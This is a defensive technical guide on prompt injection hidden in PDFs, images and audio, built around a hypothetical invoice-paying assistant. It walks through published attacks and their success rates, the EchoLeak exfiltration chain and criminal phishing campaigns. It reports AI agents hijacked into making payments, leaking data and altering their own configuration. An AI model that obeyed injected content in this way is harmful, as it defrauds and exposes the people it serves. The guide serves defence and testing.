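# Defending production systems against prompt injection hidden in images, documents and audio

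## How an instruction hidden in a file reaches a model

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that takes in text and predicts what should follow. The attacker puts an instruction in text or other content that the model will read, and the model follows it in place of the user's instruction or in addition to it. The attacker can type the instruction into the application (direct injection) or plant it in material that the model reads for somebody else (indirect injection). Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) names emails, documents and calendar invites as possible carriers, and theft of the user's data as a possible aim.

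The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when most systems built on language models only wrote text. Many now use vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, and many work as agents. An agent acts over several steps by issuing tool calls, which are structured outputs that make the surrounding software send an email, pay a bill or click on a screen. An injected instruction can therefore make an agent move money, as well as mislead the person reading its output.

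### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's input to the database separately so that it is never treated as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent protection. The developer joins the application's instructions and the untrusted content into a single prompt, and the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all of it. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's system to approve the application, nothing in the model's design marks that line as data. The post calls such a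 model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component whose privileges a less privileged party can misuse.

Developers try to separate instructions from data by enclosing each part of the prompt in role tags, which mark it as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and by training the model to treat tool output as information, not orders. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether this separation holds inside the model. They put identical passages of web text inside five different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then gave the model a conversation about gardening in which every line carried the user tag, including lines written in the style of the model's own reasoning.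 For those lines, style outweighed the tag. On average, the probe put the probability that they were the model's reasoning at 85% and that they were user text at 2%.

The same measure predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. In another experiment, text that imitated a model's reasoning succeeded 61% of the time. Rewording the text to remove that style but keep the argument cut the rate to 10%. This is good evidence that style causes the confusion in text, but the experiments did not cover images or audio. Outsiders also cannot repeat the probe measurements on closed commercial models, because the probes need access to a model's internals.

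Ye and colleagues also give two reasons why a model might resist an injection. It may correctly represent the text as file content, in which case the wording hardly matters. Or the wording may resemble attacks from its training, in which case a new wording may get through. They argue that current models resist injections mostly for the second reason. A high score against known attacks is therefore weaker evidence of security than it seems.

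### An assistant that pays invoices

A hypothetical company runs an accounts-payable assistant. Suppliers email invoices to a shared address, mostly as PDFs, sometimes as scans or phone photos, and occasionally with a voice note. The assistant reads the mailbox, extracts the payee, amount and bank account, pays the bill, and writes to suppliers and staff.

| Input | Who controls it | How it can reach the model |
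|---|---|---|
| System instructions, tool definitions | The company's developers | Text |
| Request from an accounts clerk | The clerk | Text |
| Supplier records, payment limits | Finance staff | Text returned by a tool |
| Email subject and body | The sender | Text |
| PDF invoice | The sender | Text layer, page images, OCR, metadata |
| Scan or photo | The sender | Image, OCR, metadata |
| Voice note | The sender | Sound, transcript, metadata |

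The sender may be a genuine supplier, a criminal posing as one, or someone who has broken into a supplier's mailbox. In *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a study of image attacks on commercial models, the attacker likewise controls an outside image but not the user's request, the system instructions, the tool definitions or the chat history.

An attacker's potential gain depends mostly on the tools the assistant can use. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. Here, the attacker could have the assistant send a payment to the attacker's account, forward other suppliers' correspondence outside the company, or write to a manager from the company's real address to ask for an approval. A less ambitious attack could still profit by telling the assistant to skip the check for duplicates, so that the company pays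 one invoice twice.

Indirect prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, although the two often share a benchmark. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get past the developer's rules, usually to obtain forbidden content, whereas in indirect prompt injection the user is a victim. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to protect the accounts clerk, because "pay £4,000 to this account" is an ordinary request in an accounts department and only its source makes it an attack. Success rates also don't carry over between the two. As Chen and colleagues point out, a jailbreaking user has already supplied the malicious goal, so the image has no legitimate task to override.

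### The routes from file to model

A PDF holds two versions of each page. Drawing commands and font shapes produce what a person sees, while a machine-readable text layer serves search, copying and screen readers. The PDF standard does not require the two to match. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, built 25 techniques for making them differ, grouped into four families. One family adds text that the page does not show, for instance because it lies off the page or under a picture. The other three work on words that are visible on the page, so a filter for hidden text finds nothing. One declares different text for those words, another changes the order in which software extracts them, and the third exploits incomplete font information.

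An invoice could thus show the clerk one bank account while the model receives another. That is falsified data rather than an injected instruction, and Liu and Ming tested false statements, not commands. However, the same difference between what the clerk sees and what the model receives would also let an attacker hide an instruction.

The second route is the page image. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes extracting both text and page images from a PDF and sending both to any model with vision. Anthropic's *PDF support* and Google's *Document understanding* describe much the same for the Claude and Gemini models. An attacker can use the image for typographic injection, which places an instruction in the picture as readable text, or for an adversarial perturbation, which uses computed pixel changes to steer the model without readable words. Google also resizes pages, shrinking large ones to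 at most 3,072 by 3,072 pixels and enlarging small ones to 768 by 768. A scanner that inspects the original file may therefore examine a different picture from the one the model receives.

OpenAI extracts the text from Word and PowerPoint files and drops embedded images, and its documentation recommends converting the file to PDF when charts matter. Following this sensible advice also allows an instruction hidden in any picture in the file to reach the model.

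Systems usually read scans with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns text in an image into machine-readable text. A company can also start using OCR without noticing. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many providers, by default uses a model's own PDF handling, or an OCR engine if the model has none. If the model doesn't accept images, OpenRouter sends it only the parsed text. Changing the model can therefore change how a PDF reaches it, even if the company's own code stays the same. OCR gives a text filter something to inspect, but it may also strengthen an injection, because models follow instructions in text more readily than instructions in images.

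An instruction can be hidden in a file's metadata. Photos carry EXIF fields, which can include a caption, and sound files carry ID3 tags for details such as the title. Schneider (2026), in the practitioner's guide *Multimodal prompt injection*, warns that if an application passes these fields to the model, an instruction in them bypasses all analysis of the picture. Schneider says most teams neither strip nor check the fields.

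A model can receive audio directly or as a transcript. OpenAI's *Voice agents* describes both designs: a single model that interprets the sound itself, and a chained pipeline in which one component transcribes the speech for a text model. The chained design lets a company store the transcript and check it before the text model responds, while the direct design produces no intermediate text. Google likewise lets Gemini models analyse audio files, including details a bare transcript would omit, such as who is speaking and with what emotion. A company using the direct design could produce a separate transcript for checking, but it would record the transcriber's interpretation of the sound, which may differ from the model's. Schneider describes research on perturbations that target a direct model's audio encoder, since there is no transcription step to attack.

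### Why one check does not cover another route

Practitioners complain that the available tools read only text. Reading text is necessary, but it covers at most one of the routes by which a hidden instruction can reach a model. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026), a benchmark for hidden instructions in PDFs, notes that a detector limited to embedded text may miss an attack in the rendered pixels, while one limited to OCR may miss hidden objects in the file. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a detector for hidden prompts, describes content that a common extraction tool skips but ChatGPT still picks up. Once software has converted a PDF to plain text, the words remain, but a detector can no longer tell from the text that they were white, tiny or off the page.

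The best evidence comes from Liu and Ming, who submitted their documents to seven commercial services in March 2026. Every service let through at least 12 of the 25 gaps. The worst result was 21, from GPT-5.4 on OpenAI's own programming interface (API). According to OpenAI's documentation, the model had the page image as well as the text, so supplying the accurate image did not neutralise the false text.

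A model's name explained little about how many of the 25 gaps it let through. GPT-5.4 let through 17 instead of 21 when the researchers reached it through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Three Anthropic models of very different ability let through the same 15. Gemini 3 let through 12 by API and none in its web chat, even when the researchers padded the document to 40 and then 80 pages. At 120 pages, with the attack on the last page, the web chat let through 21. Liu and Ming infer that the service had switched from page images to text extraction, and the user saw no sign of it.

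The accounts-payable team has to establish which routes are open for each file type, on the exact service it uses and with files as long as its suppliers send. That should remain true even as vendors update their services and these counts go out of date. The team would learn very little from testing the same model in a browser window. A model that resists text attacks may still be vulnerable to attacks hidden in images. Chen and colleagues found image injections that worked where text injections had failed even after repeated revision.

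### What to measure, and what counts as production-grade

The attack success rate, one of three measures that recur in the research, is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two versions can differ widely. Liu and Ming counted a gap as exposed if an attack worked in at least one of ten calls. This standard is generous to the attacker, but most of the exposed gaps also met a stricter one of eight in ten. The attacker's goal needs to be stated too, because repeating a false bank account in a summary is a less serious failure than paying money into it.

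An attack is adaptive if the attacker repeatedly revises it in response to how the defended system behaves. Chen and colleagues automated this process. One model generates new wordings, the target responds, another model scores the responses, and the best attempt becomes the starting point for the next round. A low success rate per attempt offers limited protection against such an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, and resending an identical file may achieve nothing, which is why attackers revise. An assistant that answers every invoice with a detailed message also gives the sender the feedback needed to do so.

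A filter is a separate classifier or model that inspects content before the main model reads it, or inspects the output afterwards. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags as attacks. Suppose the company receives 4,000 invoices a month, four of them malicious. A filter with a 1% false positive rate that catches all four will also hold about 40 harmless invoices. The rate depends heavily on the type of document. In a scanner built by Liu and Ming, a rule for detecting suspicious font data flagged 0.24% of ordinary web PDFs but 6.81% of academic papers. Harmless invoices can also resemble attacks, since an honest supplier may well write "please disregard our previous invoice".

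In what follows, a defence is production-grade if it meets five conditions:

- A company can use it in a live system today, as a product, a maintained library or a documented setting.
- Its documentation states which file types and routes it covers.
- Somebody has measured it on relevant attacks. For the invoice assistant, that means instructions in files and not jailbreaks typed by users.
- Its errors and costs are known, including false positives, delay and price.
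- Somebody maintains it.

The second and third conditions will exclude many marketing claims. David C advises buyers to avoid any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to choose suppliers who understand how their product reduces it. The fifth condition matters because the underlying systems keep changing. The number of gaps that Liu and Ming found open on OpenAI's service fell from 21 to 18 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but the next change may not help the defender.

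## Which image attacks work against commercial models

Published success rates for image attacks range from 0 to 100%, sometimes for the same attack. Much of the difference comes from how much access and information the researchers gave the attacker. Some attacks require the model's weights, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret for GPT, Claude and Gemini. Others require hundreds of trial queries or advance knowledge of what the user will ask, while the least demanding attacks need only one image.

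An attacker who emails a malicious invoice to a company's accounts-payable assistant cannot obtain the weights of the commercial model behind it. The attacker can easily send one image and guess the request the model will receive with it, because the assistant handles every invoice in much the same way. The company would notice a thousand test invoices, but an attacker who guesses which model it uses can open an account with the same provider and test images there.

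### Perturbations computed from a model's weights

To compute an adversarial perturbation, the attacker chooses a target output and uses the model's weights to calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter that output's probability. Software adjusts the pixels and repeats the calculation until the model produces the target output. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023) demonstrated this on fairly simple open-source models, without limiting how visible the changes could be.

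Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Multimodal OS Agents with Malicious Image Patches*, applied the method to an agent that operates a Windows computer by looking at screenshots. They assumed the attacker controls only a patch of the screen, such as the wallpaper or a picture in a social media post, and they changed each colour value by at most 25 on a scale of 255. An attack counted as a success only if the agent wrote a program of 33 or 52 tokens exactly as the attacker intended. A patch computed for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair but never on a different screenshot. Patches computed over 12 requests and 12 screenshots together also worked on new ones, in 75% to 100% of attempts depending on how much randomness the model's settings allowed.

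Researchers computed one patch on three models in Meta's open-weight Llama 3.2 family. It hijacked all three but failed on a fourth Llama 3.2 model that they had not used to compute it. A company that runs an open-weight model should take this attack seriously, since anyone can download the weights. To attack a commercial model, the attacker has to compute the patch on a different model and hope that it transfers, and this patch did not transfer even to another model in the same family.

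*Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports much better transfer to commercial models. Its attack, CoTTA, uses freely available image encoders, the components that convert a picture into numbers a model can process. It lays very faint text over the picture, then computes pixel changes that shift the encoders' representation of the picture towards that text. When the user asked for a caption, the response contained the attacker's sentence for 74% of images on GPT-4o, 53% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 2.5 and 7% on Claude 4.5.

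The scoring behind those figures was lenient. A language model rated how close the output came to the attacker's sentence, from 0 to 1, and Ding and colleagues counted any rating above 0.3 as a success. The average rating on GPT-4o was 0.339, so the successes averaged at most about 0.46, even if every failure scored zero. CoTTA was more precise when it forced a stock wrong answer to a science question, which is far easier than forcing a payment with the right account number. Its success rates on the science task were 82%, 58%, 79% and 2% on the same four models.

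Chen and colleagues tried CoTTA on newer models with harder goals. It never made GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 issue the attacker's tool call, but it succeeded on Gemini 3.1 Pro in 10% of cases. Two other perturbation attacks never succeeded. The researchers built one of these themselves, using three small open-weight vision-language models and setting no limit on how much it could distort the image.

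They suggest that the number of possible outputs explains the failure. An image classifier with *K* labels has *K* possible answers, whereas a language model with a vocabulary of *N* tokens has *N*ᴸ possible outputs of length *L*. With 100,000 tokens, a 20-token tool call has 10¹⁰⁰ possible outputs. A perturbation that shifts a model's output in roughly the right direction may change a label, but a single wrong character in a function name makes the tool call fail.

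### Readable text, revised over many attempts

Chen and colleagues' Repeat-After-Me attack needs no access to the model's weights. It adds one line of readable text to the top of the image, dictating how the model's answer should begin. The model can comply and still answer the user, whereas most earlier typographic injections were meant to make it drop the user's task and take up another.

The researchers built two scenarios of 100 tasks each. In both, the user asks an ordinary question about a scanned document from DocVQA, a public test collection. In the tool-call scenario, the model has a tool that it may use only if the user's request explicitly requires it. The attack succeeds only if the model calls the tool in the format that software would execute, with every argument correct. In the private-data scenario, the system instructions include an invented person's details and a rule against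 revealing them. The attack succeeds if one particular detail appears in the answer.

For each task, the researchers' automated attacker revised the line, trying 32 versions per round for up to 50 rounds, or 1,600 queries. The success rates below are the share of attacked tasks in which at least one version worked.

| Attack | Tool call: GPT-5.5 | Tool call: Opus 4.7 | Tool call: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Private data: GPT-5.5 | Private data: Opus 4.7 | Private data: Gemini 3.1 Pro |
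|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations (best of three attacks) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain written instruction | 9% | 0% | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Repeat-After-Me | 47% | 47% | 85% | 99% | 90% | 99% |

On three open-weight models, Repeat-After-Me obtained the tool call in 85% to 100% of cases. In one successful attack on GPT-5.5, the user asked about a financial document and the model issued a transfer of $3,000 to an account named in the image. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 answered the user's question and then disclosed the protected record, so the start of its response might have looked normal to someone checking only whether it had done the task.

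Extracting private data was easier than triggering a tool call on all three commercial models. Such a leak matters most when the answer can reach the attacker, which is possible with the invoice assistant because it writes to suppliers. To trigger a tool call, an attacker usually needs to know the tool's name and argument format. These are public for off-the-shelf products and private for in-house assistants, but Chen and colleagues point out that the same attack offers a new way to steal system prompts, which may well describe the tools.

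Most successful attacks on the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, depended on repeated revision. A single unrevised line worked in 6% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 4% on Opus 4.7, compared with 32% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Starting from a library of lines that had worked before raised the success rate on Gemini to 75% but left the other two at 6%. Their rates reached 47% only with repeated revision. Successful attacks took a median of one round on Gemini, 12 on GPT-5.5 (roughly 380 queries) and 17 on Opus 4.7 (roughly 540 queries).

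The attacker does not have to send these queries to the victim. Lines tuned on one document and question still worked in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro when moved to another document with a different question. Lines tuned on Opus 4.7 worked in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini. An attacker who knows neither the model nor the request would presumably succeed less often than in either test. The invoice sender can at least predict the request, so limiting the number of invoices per sender would not prevent the tuning that makes this attack effective.

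Chen and colleagues attached the image to the user's message. They expect the attack to work less well when a tool returns the image, because developers train models to give tool output less authority, but they did not test this. An invoice assistant could receive images either way, and the developer who wrote the mailbox code may have chosen one without thinking about security.

### Why earlier success rates do not carry over

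Many earlier tests gave the model no request that competed with the injected text. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, for example, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote instructions into photographs and sent them to GPT-4-turbo without a request, aiming to make the model output a fixed string instead of a description. Bright, clearly visible text succeeded 73% to 100% of the time, depending on which of 12 wordings was used. This shows that the model could read the text and would act on it when given no other task, but a real assistant nearly always has one.

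*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2025) tested fake pop-ups on agents that read the screen. Across five models from 2024, agents clicked the pop-up in an average of 86% of the steps where one was on the screen. However, the default attack assumed that the attacker knew the user's request. The pop-up summarised that request and gave the agent the exact place to click. When the attacker had to guess the request from what was on the screen, the click rate fell by 61% in relative terms.

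A fake virus warning, which requires no knowledge of the user's request, still drew clicks in 90% of steps from an agent that saw only screenshots, but the rate dropped to 11% when the pop-up no longer supplied coordinates. Zhang and colleagues did not let the clicks take effect, so the experiment measured distraction rather than theft or damage.

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents attempted a malicious task and how often they completed it. Its 306 test cases used imitations of three websites (Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News), Messenger and an email service. Pop-ups, chat messages or emails told the agent to do things such as upload a private file or run a command. On the three websites, six models running in the open-source Browser-Use framework attempted the task in at least 94.7% of cases. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, running in Anthropic's own computer-use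 framework, completion rates ranged from 17% on the BBC site to 46% on Messenger.

The higher figures are weak evidence about image attacks because the malicious text was also in the page's HTML, which browser agents can read directly. Cao and colleagues therefore did not isolate the effect of the image on those agents. Chen and colleagues put plain written instructions in the style of VPI-Bench in images alone, tested them on the 2026 models with an unrelated user task, and got the 0% to 18% in the table above.

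VPI-Bench's email tests are closely relevant to the invoice assistant. On the email platform, every agent completed between 30% and 50% of the malicious tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task in 97% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in only 17% when the user had asked for a summary. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so an instruction to send one more looked plausible. The invoice assistant routinely pays bills and writes to suppliers, so an injected payment would fit its work far better than it fits a question about a scanned advertisement. Tests with an unrelated user task may therefore understate the danger to such a system.

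### How well an attacker can hide the text

By default, Repeat-After-Me puts its text on a black band at the top of the page, where a clerk who opened the invoice would notice it. Chen and colleagues varied the position and size of the text and faded the band towards the colour of the page, one change at a time, and measured the attack's success in the tool-call scenario.

| Appearance of the text | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
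|---|---|---|---|
| Default: top of page, one full line, highest contrast | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Centre of page | 0% | 18% | 63% |
| Left side | 14% | 1% | 36% |
| Right side | 6% | 7% | 45% |
| 8-pixel letters | 5% | 7% | 76% |
| Medium contrast | 30% | 26% | 82% |
| Lowest contrast | 0% | 0% | 77% |

Making the text hard for a person to see removed nearly all of the attack's success on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Older studies also found that less visible text works less well. Nagaraja and colleagues reached a 64% success rate on GPT-4-turbo with text slightly brighter than its background, but 18% when the colours matched. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* likewise reports that larger and more opaque text has a stronger effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, followed text almost as often when a person would probably miss it as when it was on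 a black band, so having staff look at invoices gives a company using that model little protection.

In July 2026, the AI security company DeepKeep reported an attack it calls InkJect. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) explains that the attacker places an image in a public code repository and waits for a coding agent to use that repository. The image contains white text on a white background, or text skewed so that OCR cannot read it. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page and the model also built a login system with an administrator account for the attacker. *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 all followed both kinds of hidden text, although they would have refused the same instructions as ordinary text.

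InkJect's findings can be reconciled with the 0% that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored at the lowest contrast. Neither report gives a success rate, and a model that obeyed once in twenty attempts would still count as susceptible. The two tests also used different models and tasks. An agent building a website from a repository has good reason to treat the repository's contents as a specification, whereas a model answering a question about a scanned page has no reason to call a tool. The results suggest that near-invisible text can work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models when the injected task resembles the real one, but nobody has shown how often. Sood (2026), in *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG*, reports a similar risk of AI coding assistants exposing sensitive data.

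An image-scaling attack, which exploits the way services such as Google's resize images, could avoid the trade-off between hiding the text and making it work. The online notes *visual instruction injection*, which draw on work by the security firm Trail of Bits, express the attack as an inverse problem. If the user sees an image *x* and the service resizes it to *T*(*x*), the attacker searches for a normal-looking *x* such that *T*(*x*) shows the instruction. The solution depends on the resizing method, so the attacker has to know or guess which one the service uses. The instruction can be large and clear in the resized image, so insensitivity to faint text no longer protects the model. Like any other written instruction, it must still override the user's request.

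Attackers may also be able to use photographs to show people and models different things. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (2026) describes visual camouflage based on HDR gain maps, extra data in an image file that adjusts the image's brightness for screens with a wider brightness range. Many recent phones save these maps, so one would seem ordinary in a photo of an invoice.

Image attacks can use symbols instead of words. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* demonstrates picture puzzles in which a row of icons stands for a computer command, such as reading or deleting a file. Models trained to reason about images solve the puzzle and write the command. Defences that depend on OCR miss these attacks because there is no text to extract and filter. But NVIDIA gives no success rates and describes no competing user task, and it is hard to see how a few icons could specify a payee, an amount and an account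 number. The demonstrations justify checking what the assistant does regardless of what the filter finds, but not much testing on invoices.

### Combining an image with a message

An invoice normally arrives with an email, so the attacker controls both text and an image. Chen and colleagues tested this combination on a simulation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, connected to a public Discord channel. OpenClaw's system instructions forbid the model to follow instructions in outside data, and the software wraps messages from strangers in further warnings. The attacker, an untrusted member of the channel, tried to make the agent overwrite one of its own configuration files. OpenClaw loads these files into its system instructions each time it starts, so the attacker's text would remain in the agent's instructions after a restart. For the attack to succeed, the agent also had to make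 the change without posting anything in the channel.

Text alone never succeeded on GPT-5.5, even after repeated revision, but succeeded in 32% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers kept the text message simple and revised the image instead, success rose to 90% on GPT-5.5 and 100% on Gemini. They then sent one of the resulting images, with a message, to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini in an isolated environment, and the agent downloaded and ran a malicious script.

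The experiment did not include an image-only attack on OpenClaw, so it does not show how much of the 90% the image would have achieved without the message. The message mattered because it imitated the end of the untrusted section and made what followed look as if it came from the agent's owner. A team that tested the email body and the attachment separately could find both fairly safe and miss the attack that combines them. None of the basic defences the researchers tried in their document tests brought attack success close to zero on all three commercial models.

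### Ranking the attacks for the invoice assistant

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, which succeed the three commercial models in these tests. Chen and colleagues tested none of the new models, so their figures of 47% and 85% may be too high or too low for a company choosing a model today. It would be unwise to assume they are too high, because newer models sometimes did worse than older ones in VPI-Bench. On the Amazon site, Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed 32% of the malicious tasks, while the older Sonnet 3.5 completed 4%. On the BBC site, GPT-5 completed 96% and GPT-4o completed 49%. A more capable model may resist attacks better, but it can also carry out an attacker's instructions more competently.

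An attack's requirements are likely to change more slowly than its success rate, so they are a better basis for deciding what to test first.

| Priority | Attack | What the attacker needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Readable text in the page image, with a matching email | One invoice, plus practice on the same provider's model | The highest measured success at exact, harmful tool calls |
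| High on Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium elsewhere | Near-invisible text | The same | Evades human review, but often fails on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 |
| Medium | Image scaling | One picture, plus knowledge of how the service resizes it | Could hide large, clear text, but lacks measured success rates on current models |
| Low | Symbols without words | One picture | Escapes OCR, but cannot easily express a payment |
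| Low | Adversarial perturbations | The model's weights, or luck with transfer | 0% to 10% on commercial models |
| Not applicable | Pop-ups | An agent that operates a screen | The assistant reads files and calls tools |

The ranking applies only to the current system. If the company switched to an open-weight model to save money or keep invoices in-house, perturbations would become a high-priority attack too, because the attacker could download the same weights. If the company let the assistant log in to suppliers' websites to collect invoices, pop-ups would also become a threat.

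## Attacks seen outside the laboratory

Criminals use whichever attack takes the least money and effort, which may not be the one that works best in research. It may be an ordinary fake invoice with no prompt injection in it. Reports of attacks outside the laboratory can help an accounts-payable team decide what to defend against first, but an attack described as "real-world" may be either a crime or a researcher's demonstration on a live product. Some people also plant hidden prompts for other reasons, such as to win a court case.

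### Criminals' emails, web pages and tools

The case closest to the invoice assistant is a phishing campaign that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Barracuda, an email security company, analyzed the campaign in October, as *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes. The email included a password-protected attachment, the password to open it, and a hidden instruction that could make the assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent. It came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it pass sender-reputation filters.

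Barracuda found that attackers often hide such instructions in HTML comments, in text made invisible by styling, in Base64 (an encoding that turns data into ordinary characters) or in zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. In one real-world example, hidden text in an invoice email instructed the AI summariser to add a fake priority action changing a supplier's payment details, so that an employee would wire money to the attacker. The invoice assistant pays bills itself, so a similar instruction could succeed without deceiving any employee. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino mentions no victim.

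In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two campaigns and listed 11 web domains. In one campaign, attackers imitated the documentation of a Python library. They placed text off the screen instructing coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence, and repeated the instruction in metadata meant for search engines. In the other, attackers imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, and used hidden text to present the fake site as the official one.

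Zscaler tested 26 models in an isolated environment, using an agent with payment tools and no spending limit. Four models paid for the licence: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each classified the fake DeBank site as legitimate in one scenario, but no model did so when it also had the official site for comparison. The invoice assistant can use its supplier records for a similar comparison, provided that an email cannot change them.

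These tests do not show that anyone lost money. According to SC Media, the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none for the amount the page requested. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes financial losses to the campaigns, but Zscaler's post documents none. A Zscaler research director told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen small sums to stay within agents' spending limits. If so, a spending limit would reduce the loss from each attack but would not stop the attack.

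Criminals can also buy tools for indirect prompt injection, as Underhill (2026) reported in August in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, the research behind that report, found tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invites and web pages, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. One sample PDF looked like a non-disclosure agreement but contained an instruction to send all spreadsheets to an outside address. None of the malware scanners on the VirusTotal service flagged it.

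Proofpoint doubted that a model would process the instruction where the seller had put it in the file, but it also saw criminals testing white text on a white background. It had not seen criminals use hidden text regularly or at scale, and speculated that deceiving people still works too well for criminals to change their methods. The calendar invites can enter a victim's calendar even if the victim doesn't accept them, and an assistant may then summarise them.

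Other attackers target the models that inspect content. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research arm Unit 42, describes a scam advertisement containing a hidden instruction for an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a working review system. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reports a prompt in a malicious script, presumably meant to make the model analysing the script refuse to continue. Apostol's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (2025) describes phishing emails that may have carried prompts for the same purpose. If the invoice company uses a language model as a filter, it should hold any invoice that the filter refuses to analyse.

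Barracuda, Zscaler, Proofpoint and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so they have an interest in making the threat look serious. A confirmed victim would help them do that, although confidentiality might prevent them from naming one. Barracuda, Zscaler and Proofpoint reported no confirmed losses, which suggests that these attacks were still at an early stage or that investigators could not see their results.

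### EchoLeak and other flaws in live products

Researchers have demonstrated more damaging attacks on live products. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how an email could make Copilot send company data to an attacker:

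1. The attacker emailed an employee. Microsoft's injection filter let the message through because its instructions seemed to address the employee and never mentioned AI.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a work question, and Copilot retrieved the email as relevant material. The attacker had made this more likely by covering many common workplace subjects in one long message.
3. Copilot's model now had the email and internal company data in the same prompt. It followed the instruction to put the most sensitive information into a web address.
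4. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them.
5. The address was for an image, so the employee's browser tried to load it without a click.
6. The browser accepted images only from approved sites. The attacker therefore routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, and that service passed the data to the attacker's server.

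The email also told Copilot not to mention it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that the victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

EchoLeak's instruction arrived as text, and the attack then used an image to carry data out of the company. The instruction read like normal business correspondence and did not depend on being invisible, so a scanner looking for white or tiny letters could have missed it. The invoice assistant would face the same problem with an email asking staff to include recent account details in their reply "for reconciliation".

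Microsoft rated the severity of the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published the details in June, and said no customers had been affected. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind because it worked on a production system, but they do not report any theft by criminals.

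Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. Aim sells protection against this type of flaw, but the sequence of steps supports the claim, because Microsoft controlled every component that failed. A company building its own assistant, however, can keep other suppliers' data out of the prompt when the assistant reads an outside email, and can block outgoing requests.

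*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it is connected to Gmail. Visually hidden instructions in an email made the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and visit a web address that included the data. The researchers reported that the attack worked in every repeated controlled test. Because the request came from the provider's servers, the victim's browser and company computers might have no record of it.

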